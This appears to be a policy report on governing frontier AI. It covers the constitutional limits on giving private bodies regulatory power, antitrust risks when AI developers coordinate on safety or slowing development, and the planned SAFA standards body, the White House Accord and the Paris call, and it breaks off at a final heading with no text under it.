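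In 2020 Congress authorised a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to propose national rules on doping and racetrack safety, under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Authority can also investigate, impose fines and sue people who break the rules. Two federal appeals courts have reached opposite conclusions about these enforcement powers.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and Ohio, upheld the law in December 2025. It reasoned that a judge, and potentially the FTC, can review every penalty, and that the FTC could write rules requiring the Authority to get permission before bringing a case. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas and Louisiana, found the enforcement powers unconstitutional in June 2026. It objected that the Authority can investigate and charge people without the FTC's approval, and that a penalty takes effect immediately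 unless someone suspends it. Someone under investigation might also settle before the FTC saw the case.

The federal government has sided with the Authority. Its Supreme Court brief, *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), describes the Authority as a body that proposes rules and assists the FTC, whereas the Fifth Circuit had concluded that the Authority was in charge. Parties in both cases have asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and their petitions were still pending on 8 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law remains in force in most of the country, but a court order prevents the Authority from enforcing it in Louisiana, according to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*.

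The compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan would raise the same issue. If a private body failed a model and the ban took effect immediately, the developer could lose months of sales before an official had reviewed the tests. Congress could avoid this by letting the body recommend and an agency decide. It would then have to choose between making the developer wait for the agency's decision, and lose sales, and allowing a release that might put the public at risk. A fixed waiting period in the statute might be the safest choice legally, since Congress, not the private body, would then be holding the model back.

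Another option is to make the body part of the government. The Supreme Court has treated Amtrak, the national passenger railway, as governmental despite its corporate form, because the government created it, controls its board and sets its goals. Congress can give such a body more power if it also gives clear instructions. But if the government appoints most of the board, the body may be further from self-regulation than many developers want, and its leaders might need formal appointment as federal officers.

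The doctrine applies only to power that comes from the federal government, so this constitutional problem doesn't arise when developers voluntarily sign a contract that lets a private hub inspect and expel them.

### Slower rules

A mandate can make rules slower to change. FINRA may wait up to 240 days for the SEC's decision on a proposal, eight times the longest review period Hassabis suggests for an AI model. Even a definition can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

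The law could avoid much of this delay by setting the duty and leaving the technical details to the testers. A statute could require developers to submit models for testing and let the testers change the questions as often as they liked. Hassabis expects to update the tests about every three months. But the non-delegation cases limit this flexibility, because a private body that raised the pass mark might be making a new rule, which an agency would need to approve.

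### Capture with the force of law

An industry can come to control the body that is supposed to regulate it, which economists call regulatory capture. This can happen in a voluntary consortium too, but a developer that thinks the rules are unfair can leave. Once the law makes those rules compulsory, the developer has to follow them or stop doing business.

Capture can make rules too weak. Kahn reports that FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, thought its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA gave no firm its new "restricted" label for high-risk firms in the first year, although SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities cases, so it may have an interest in finding fault, but it based its count on public records that others can check.

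Capture can also make rules too strict for newcomers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that a complicated approval process would require, but a start-up may not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its dominance.

Anthropic's spending and revenue thresholds would exempt most start-ups, and Hassabis's plan would exempt any model below the frontier. But under his plan the standards body would choose the benchmarks, so a captured board could still decide which competitors had to comply.

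FINRA protects itself by giving public representatives more seats on its board than the industry has. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. They would instead let AI companies fund shared testing tools, through a body such as MLCommons, but not the work of defining what counts as safe. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient.

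These measures would also help a voluntary consortium, but its members could abandon them when they became inconvenient. A law can make them permanent, and a supervising agency can overrule a captured board. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the government must always keep the authority to act when private evaluators fail.

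### Less candour

Developers will share less if each report can lead to a fine. Suppose that a developer loses *r* when it reports an incident, and *h* if it hides the incident and inspectors discover it. If the chance of discovery is *p*, reporting costs the developer less only when:

*r* < *p* × *h*

If inspectors discover one hidden incident in five, the penalty for concealment has to be more than five times *r*, the cost of reporting, to deter developers from hiding incidents. With a $10 million fine for an incident that the developer reports itself, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million. A promise not to fine developers for incidents they report promptly would reduce *r*, so a smaller penalty would be enough. Developers might still lose customers or face lawsuits, so *r* would not fall to zero.

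A law can improve candour if it penalises developers more for hiding an incident than for reporting it. Anthropic's framework would give developers 15 days to report a critical incident, fine those that failed to, and exempt the reports from public-records requests. It would also forbid companies to retaliate against employees who reported concerns in good faith, which would make hidden incidents more likely to be discovered. An AI law could also follow the aviation reporting programmes, which protect people who make honest mistakes but not those who are deliberately reckless.

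No law can require a developer to report something it has chosen not to look for. Developers would still need a voluntary channel, such as the Frontier Model Forum's, to report near misses and warning signs they only partly understand.

### Dependence on the government

A hub that relies on a government agency is exposed to changes in the agency's policy and staff. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. According to Kahn, the Trump administration had replaced its original choice for director because he had once worked for Anthropic. An agency with this much turnover might support strict testing one year and ignore it the next, or favour some developers over others.

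Developers already depend on the government, even without a formal mandate. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Axios reports that the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules to follow. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to government-vetted partners.

A good statute would make such decisions more predictable. Anthropic's proposed safeguards would require the agency to treat models with equivalent capabilities alike, and would let developers challenge its decisions quickly in court. OpenAI wants Congress to establish CAISI permanently, with its own legal powers and funding, so that it would be harder to sideline. Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw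 either.

Congress could still repeal the law or cut the agency's budget. A private hub with federal powers cannot fully protect itself against either, because the non-delegation doctrine requires the agency to keep the final decision. If the agency stopped approving the hub's rules or reviewing its cases, the hub would have only the powers in its members' contract.

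## Does competition law require a mandate before rivals coordinate?

US competition law does not require a mandate before rivals share a vulnerability or agree on a common test, as long as they do not share their commercial plans. Agreeing to withhold a model that fails the test, or to slow development together, is much riskier. A contract between developers does not remove that risk, because it is itself the kind of agreement the law restricts. To remove it, they would need a statute that requires or exempts the restraint. In September 2026 Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, federal officials were sceptical, and within a week subscribers had sued four developers over an alleged pact to slow down.

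### Agreements that restrain trade

The main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 law that prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the rule only to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also covers only agreements, so Anthropic can delay its own model for as long as it likes, but it may break the law if it and OpenAI agree to delay their models.

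Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without examining their effects. These include price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's guide to agreements on the pace of AI development. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

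Whether a court applies the per se rule or the rule of reason often decides the case. A company that has made a per se illegal agreement cannot defend it by showing that customers were better off. Under either rule, customers who win can recover three times their losses. The Justice Department can also prosecute executives for the worst per se violations.

A restriction may avoid outright condemnation if it is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. If two developers tested each other's unreleased models and agreed to wait two weeks before launch to fix any problems they found, a court would probably ask whether the testing required the delay. If they agreed to hold back all new models for a year without any joint work, a court could more easily treat the agreement as a plain restriction of output.

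A safety motive is not a defence in itself. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, ruling that a company can defend a restriction on the grounds that it improves competition, but not on the grounds that competition is too dangerous.

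The case for jointly slowing AI development comes close to that second argument. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement in July 2026 that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If competition is the problem, a joint slowdown works by reducing competition among developers.

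### Four safety activities

| Activity | Likely treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a vulnerability | Rule of reason, with little risk | The warning reveals costs, launch dates or product plans |
| Agreeing on a common test | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Members design the test to keep a competitor out |
| Agreeing not to release a model that fails | Uncertain, with serious risk | Members also hold back models that passed |
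| Agreeing to slow development | High risk of outright condemnation | The slowdown is not part of any joint project |

A warning about a jailbreak helps the recipient repair its safeguards but reveals little about what the sender will charge or sell. But testers with access to a rival's unreleased model learn what the rival is about to launch. Lawfare notes that this kind of collaboration may face greater antitrust uncertainty.

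Competitors in many industries write technical standards together, so a common test is not unusual, but letting competitors set the pass mark is a problem. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a critical newsletter article by aicentral, argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. For example, large developers could require a security process that only they could afford, even if a cheaper one worked as well.

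An agreement not to release models that fail a safety test is the hardest to classify as lawful or unlawful. Its defenders could argue that customers benefit from knowing that no member sells a dangerous model, and that developers still compete to build one that passes. But the members would have agreed to withhold products from customers who may want them. A court would consider how well the test identified a real danger and whether a less restrictive measure, such as a published warning, would have been enough.

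It also matters which companies have to pause work. Under Alaga and Schuett's contractual scheme, companies that had not failed any test would also have to pause certain work, so that they could not exploit a rival's delay.

An agreement to slow development carries the most antitrust risk. Amodei's proposal could include limits on computing power, training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such limits as restrictions on output. It contrasts them with a joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable. This distinction helps only if the companies do decide separately, because a shared timetable would still be an agreement on timing even if they called it "research".

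### Where developers can get legal comfort

Developers already have several ways to reduce their legal risk. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that these options leave more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. However, the options cover different activities, and some protect companies only from federal enforcers.

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce federal competition law, said in a joint statement that companies could warn each other of cyberattacks in ways unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, provided the sharing was properly designed. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the statement focused on technical material, such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, rather than prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans.

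This description fits a shared jailbreak or a warning about attempted model theft well, but not a discussion of release dates. The statement also describes only how the two agencies intend to enforce the law. Judges may find it persuasive, but it cannot stop a customer or a state from suing. Congress's 2015 exemption for cyber-threat information goes further, but it has an expiry date, so a consortium would have to check that it was still in force.

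A company can describe a planned activity to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter on whether the department would challenge it. In October 2014, the department told the security company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge TruSTAR, a platform on which companies could report cyberattacks anonymously. An AI consortium could submit its draft rules for the same review before starting work. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions.

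A letter covers only the plan the company described, so a vague request to "cooperate on safety" would achieve little. Like the 2014 statement, a letter does not bind private plaintiffs.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives stronger protection because it binds the courts, which must judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of three times that amount.

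Several developers could use the Act for a project to detect deception in AI models. The Act covers joint testing and the exchange of research information. It does not cover agreements that restrict how members sell their own separate products, or exchanges of prices and costs that the research does not need. The research project would therefore not protect the developers if they also agreed to delay their next models.

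In 2004 Congress extended the Act to organisations that develop standards. To qualify, an organisation must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process and an appeals process, and it must make decisions by consensus. A few developers writing standards in private would probably not qualify.

The extension protects the standards organisation but does not automatically protect its members. If several developers used a safety standard to exclude a competitor unlawfully, a qualifying organisation that had notified the agencies might owe the competitor only its actual losses, while the developers could owe triple damages.

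### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

Felstead quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination current law allows. Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September 2026, asking the government to mediate between developers or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

The request was worded narrowly, but Amodei also wanted developers to agree on limits to unchecked progress, which goes beyond talking. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

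OpenAI saw less need to wait. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said the work could begin without an exemption or new legislation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Lehane also saw no need for a waiver and cited the airline industry as a precedent for cooperation on safety, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

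American airlines pool reports of near misses without agreeing to fly fewer planes, so that precedent supports sharing safety information better than it supports a coordinated slowdown. Amodei and Lehane may both be right if Lehane meant technical safety work and Amodei meant a coordinated slowdown.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson was hostile to the idea. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said on 15 September. He was concerned that leading companies would use regulation to keep newcomers out and an exemption to avoid competing with each other. Hanley and Rao (2026) make a similar charge from outside government in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they too want structured safety talks.

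Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more open. On 17 September he said that the department was considering an update to the 2014 statement and that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, though none had asked for one. Law360 does not identify the regulators the companies approached, and they may have gone to the department later.

Jonathan Kanter, who led the department's antitrust division under President Biden, also thought an exemption unnecessary, because the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. But officials have not promised to ignore such work. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the division, declined to comment on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sharing information on model copying, but said his team monitored this kind of activity, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be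 AI giant* (2026).

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies reached an illegal agreement largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals. They also allege that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

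The plaintiffs object to companies replacing individual responsibility with a private pact. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes.

Plaintiffs will have to prove that the rivals made an agreement, and an executive can praise a rival's essay without committing the company to anything. Plaintiffs may also struggle to prove harm. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims about Google's search agreements because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would have existed without the agreements. Subscribers to AI services might similarly have to show that better models would otherwise have reached them.

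Even if the suit fails, it exposes a problem with conditional promises. When a developer publicly promises to pause if its competitors do, a plaintiff could describe that promise as an offer and a competitor's matching promise as acceptance. It is safer for each developer to make its own commitment, or for all of them to ask a government to impose the same duty on everyone.

### What has happened since

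By mid-November 2026, the request for a waiver had apparently produced neither new guidance nor a published review letter on AI pacing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, asked antitrust experts what should happen next. Most opposed an exemption, but many still wanted guidance or review letters. One expert warned agencies not to start trading off competition against safety, because the *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid it and because officials could then bring other social goals into the trade-off.

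The agencies had begun work on broader guidance before the dispute. Early in 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on how to replace their withdrawn guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, requested guidance on AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, wanted clearer rules for safety testing and standards. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the update as still in progress.

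It is unclear whether any member of Congress has introduced a bill to grant an exemption. The White House preferred the voluntary accord it announced on 29 September, in which companies agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and the FTC has opened an investigation into several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices.

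The accord does not exempt companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their plan to raise petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that such approval would not have protected them, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining immunity.

### How a hub changes the risk

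A hub can reduce the antitrust risk by keeping commercial secrets from competitors. It can anonymise and combine incident reports, remove launch dates, and pass on only what other developers need. It cannot delay reporting an urgent vulnerability until it compiles a yearly average, but the technical details are usually less commercially sensitive than the plans of the company that found the vulnerability.

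Companies can coordinate through a shared intermediary without ever meeting. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit that accused Atlantic City casino-hotels of fixing room rates through pricing software from Cendyn. The plaintiffs alleged that the hotels knowingly fed the software current, non-public prices and occupancy figures, and largely followed its recommendations. The court held that these allegations could support a claim, but it has not found the hotels liable. In August 2025 a different appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels.

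Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) attributes the different outcomes to whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. If this is right, an AI hub needs to be careful with test results for unreleased models, which could reveal who is about to launch. A hub that told each developer that the others would wait until March could help them coordinate as effectively as a meeting.

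The hub can also be liable. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), volunteers with ties to a manufacturer used an engineering society's safety code to suggest that a competitor's boiler device was unsafe. The Supreme Court held the society liable. A safety consortium could be liable in the same way if a member's employee wrote a misleading judgement about a rival's model in the consortium's name.

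A consortium could avoid much of this risk with a few rules:

- Only the hub's own staff see raw reports, and none of them works for a member.
- Reports leave out prices, costs, customers, training budgets and release dates unless the safety problem cannot be understood without them.
- Members receive technical fixes and anonymised patterns, and use them only for safety. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already has a limit like this.
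- Each developer decides separately how to respond.
- Developers outside the group can join on published conditions, and the hub explains any refusal.

The fourth rule limits what a members' contract can safely do. Penalising a member for hiding a vulnerability would be much less risky for the hub than penalising one for releasing a model, because the first penalty makes useful information available and the second takes a product off the market.

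### How EU law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. If an agreement is restrictive by object, the European Commission does not have to prove its effects, which is similar to the American per se rule. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that EU enforcers can also act without proving a formal agreement if companies exchanged information or acted in concert.

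EU law also has a general exception that could help a safety project. An agreement is lawful if it contributes to technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only the restrictions it needs, and leaves substantial competition in place. Companies normally judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies. A separate regulation exempts many research agreements, but competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, a limit that some groups of leading AI developers might exceed.

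The Commission's guidelines are fairly reassuring about common tests. Under them, a standard normally does not restrict competition if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and access to it is available on fair terms. A test that developers may ignore meets these conditions more easily than a ban on releasing models that fail it.

The Commission has also punished companies for limiting technical progress. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million over an arrangement with Daimler on cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies had legitimate technical discussions, but also avoided competing to clean emissions better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it revealed the arrangement.

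The carmakers held back a technology that reduced harm, whereas AI developers would be holding back one that might cause it. That difference might help the developers argue for an exception, but their agreement would still be subject to EU law. An American waiver would not change that, because EU rules apply to foreign companies whose agreements affect European markets.

### Which kind of mandate would help?

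A members' contract gives a hub power over its members but no protection from competition law. Government recognition may not protect it either, as the *Socony-Vacuum* case shows. A statute could protect developers by requiring all of them to pause under certain conditions, so that each would be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its rivals. Alternatively, it could allow developers to make an agreement under an agency's supervision and exempt them from antitrust claims.

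Financial regulation offers a precedent for exempting supervised agreements from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), an investor challenged the fixed commissions charged by the exchange's members. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply, because Congress had given the SEC direct power to supervise those rates. Courts are reluctant to infer such exemptions, so an AI statute would do better to state one explicitly. Having an agency approve the consortium's rules would also help satisfy the constitutional limits on giving power to private bodies.

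Developers can share vulnerabilities and design open tests without a statute, and they can ask for a review letter if a project involves unreleased models. A hub can also publish a failed test and leave the developer to decide whether to release the model. If developers agree to withhold every model that fails, a review letter alone does not make the agreement safe, because customers could still sue. A developer that wants to slow down before Congress acts should decide to do so on its own.

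## What are the largest AI developers now building, and who would control it?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body for frontier AI, but it does not appear to have launched as of early December 2026. The companies have not said who would sit on its board, who could join, or what would happen to a member that broke its rules. Two looser arrangements already exist. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and in November, ten AI companies and six governments backed a declaration called the Paris call. Neither has an announced penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Some critics accuse the largest developers of trying to control the industry in the name of safety. How easily the developers could do that through the new body depends on its board, funding and membership rules.

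### What the companies have confirmed

Most public information about the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) comes from unnamed sources. The firmest evidence is OpenAI's statement of 15 September 2026. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI confirmed it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and that the idea came from Demis Hassabis's proposal for a self-regulator like FINRA.

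According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were already discussing such a body before Amodei published his essay on 12 September. SAFA is therefore not simply a response to that essay.

The tentative name, the launch date and the absence of government oversight come from people who spoke anonymously to The Information for its 24 September article. Other outlets repeated the story but added little evidence. Stan noted that The Next Web had not verified it. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reported that the three companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

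Since then, neither the companies nor any major news organisation appears to have confirmed a launch, a chief executive or a list of members. The plan may still go ahead, as the reported target was the end of 2026 or early 2027.

### How the plan lost its federal partner

The White House drafted an executive order to create the kind of public-private regulator that the three companies had first wanted. Stan reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李's Chinese account of The Information's article, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Both explanations may be true, since officials could have lost interest once Zuckerberg and Huang objected.

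The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find consensus within the industry before the government became involved. This condition lets any large company that dislikes regulation delay it by disagreeing. The three founding companies decided to go ahead on their own, although Asianet Newsable reports that some of their representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later.

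### What SAFA would do

The Information's sources described four tasks for SAFA:

- support outside organisations that test models before release;
- write guidelines for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- define what developers' existing voluntary commitments require in practice;
- set the qualifications for independent auditors of models and companies.

The work on existing commitments could make vague promises easier to check. If a developer has said only that it "may consider" pausing development, SAFA could specify which test result should lead to a pause, who decides, and how soon the developer must explain its decision. The companies would still have to accept the stricter version.

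Setting qualifications for auditors could give SAFA more power than the task suggests. If customers, insurers or governments came to trust only auditors that SAFA had approved, auditors would need its approval to stay in business. SAFA could use that power to exclude firms with commercial ties to the developers they audit, but also to exclude an auditor that had embarrassed one of the founders.

The working group had not agreed whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members believed that CAISI, the government's testing office, lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly, and they wanted SAFA to run additional evaluations, which could find more faults. But if it did, SAFA would compete with the outside evaluators it is supposed to support and approve, and would have a reason to set qualifications that few of them could meet.

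Testing would also make SAFA much more expensive. Hassabis wrote that a standards body would need "substantial" funding to attract excellent technical staff and pay for large-scale testing. A budget like the Frontier Model Forum's would not cover much of this.

Membership was undecided too. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations would probably not cover Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. SAFA would choose the standards and benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, so it could cover these developers later if their models became capable enough. They might then face pressure to meet rules they had no part in writing.

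The reports do not set out any enforcement powers. SAFA could publish a developer's failure to comply, expel it, or do nothing.

### Who might run it

The working group had considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, for chief executive. Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were reportedly on a shortlist for chair. Candidates from both Republican and Democratic administrations could help SAFA win support in Washington. 李 adds that the group had not formally approached everyone on its list and that some might no longer be under consideration.

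The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both have rare expertise, but each would have an obvious conflict of interest. METR would presumably need SAFA's approval as an auditor, while Christiano has ties to OpenAI, one of SAFA's founders, and to CAISI, which might share SAFA's testing work. SAFA could still benefit from their advice if they stayed out of decisions that affected their own organisations.

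### The White House Accord

Five days after The Information's article, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term the administration now prefers to "artificial intelligence".) The document is one page long and commits each company to four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack into technical systems.
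2. **An internal team.** The company gives a team the power to check that the controls work and to see that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** The company works with an independent organisation that assesses the same controls.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

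The Accord creates no legal duties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single way to test models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of the Accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". Trump also called the approach self-policing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In June he had ordered a voluntary system for government officials to examine frontier models before release, so the Accord moved responsibility further towards the companies.

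Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord even though their chief executives had opposed the draft order. The Accord places much lighter demands on them. Its opening makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is close to Meta's existing position. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The White House got the consensus it wanted, but on a plan that lets each company choose its own auditor.

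The auditor reports to the company's directors, and none of the four layers requires the company to show the findings to the public, the government or its competitors. A rival would learn little about whether OpenAI was keeping its promises just from knowing that an audit had taken place. Amodei considers the Accord similar in spirit to his call for embedded evaluators, but a company could meet the Accord's terms with a short review that gave reviewers far less access than employees have.

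### The December deadlines

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories and announced dates for several of these steps. CNA reports the following timetable, in which the White House listed SpaceX as Musk's company.

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety; announced a process for putting internal controls in place |
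| 31 January 2027 | Established minimum standards for its internal controls; held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance |

The dates make compliance with the Accord easier to check. Journalists can ask each company on 1 January for the name of its auditor, and a company that cannot answer will have missed a specific deadline. But the White House announced no penalty for being late, and said only that companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting on time.

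The order of the steps could also weaken the early audits. An auditor hired in December might begin work a month before the company has to finish the minimum standards. The board committee could also meet before those standards are complete, and would then have little to measure compliance against.

SAFA could in principle supply much of what the Accord leaves open, including common test methods and a definition of a qualified auditor. The signatories have already agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. But they must hire their auditors by the end of December, and SAFA will probably not have approved any by then. If SAFA later sets strict qualifications, some companies may have to replace an auditor they have just hired, which would give them a reason to argue for looser qualifications.

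The government could still put pressure on a company that falls behind. In October, Trump created an interagency group called the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. That period ends at the start of February, just after the January deadlines. Officials could use the report to say which companies had met those deadlines, or to recommend a law. The Accord itself says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

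### The Paris call

In November 2026, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway endorsed the Paris call for AI safety and security. Ten AI companies joined them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere. BetaKit reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems, and shut down systems that go wrong. The signatories also agreed to disclose the capabilities and risks of frontier models, and to develop and follow common technical standards.

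The American and Chinese governments did not sign the declaration, and neither did Google or Meta. Their absence is serious because most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, and because a promise to shut down a faulty system means less if a competitor with a similar system hasn't made it. The declaration remains open to new signatories, but it is unclear how anyone would enforce it.

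Google's absence does not prove that it opposes international rules. On 30 November, Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's proposal for a global pact to keep AI under human control, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article.

| Developer | SAFA | White House Accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Founder | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Founder | Signed | Signed |
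| Google | Founder | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Probably outside the first evaluations | Signed | Did not sign |
| Cohere | No reported role | Not a signatory | Signed |
| Mistral | No reported role | Not a signatory | Signed |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic are involved in all three arrangements. This might help them apply the same standards everywhere, but it also gives them a say wherever developers are now discussing common rules. Cohere and Mistral have joined only the arrangement that several governments outside the US helped to lead.

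### Who objects, and why

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, made the sharpest attack on the planned standards body, accusing the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post on 13 September, he accepted that AI needs guardrails and wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

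Cohere's later decision to sign the Paris call fits this explanation. The company was willing to promise common standards alongside OpenAI and Anthropic when governments and smaller developers also took part. But Gomez also has a commercial interest. Cohere scored lowest of the twelve companies whose safety policies Stelling and colleagues assessed, so a strict standard might require it to change more than its larger rivals.

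"Cartel" is a strong word for a body that writes reporting guidelines and approves auditors, since neither task stops anyone from selling a model. The accusation would be more convincing if the founders also controlled the safety threshold for releasing a model, because they could then delay a competitor's product.

Some people in the industry told The Information that SAFA could become a barrier that keeps developers of open models from helping to write the standards. A test could also unintentionally put these developers at a disadvantage. OpenAI can run filters around a model on its own servers and change them after launch, but a developer that releases a model for download loses this control. OpenAI could therefore easily follow a rule that required such filters, but an open-model developer would find it almost impossible.

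The rule might still be justified. Safety advocates have long warned that people can customise downloadable models in ways that leave few safeguards. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether SAFA had set a demanding test because open models were dangerous or because they were cheap competitors. SAFA could make its motive easier to judge by publishing the harm each requirement is meant to prevent and letting developers show they can prevent it in another way.

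Other critics object to self-regulation itself, whoever takes part. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous. He thinks this is a reason to give the companies less power, and points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg has also criticised it, according to Stan.

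Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worries about a risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. SAFA would be open to this criticism if it repeated the Forum's existing work, but less so if it did something the Forum has avoided, such as publicly naming members that failed to meet a standard.

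### The case for starting now

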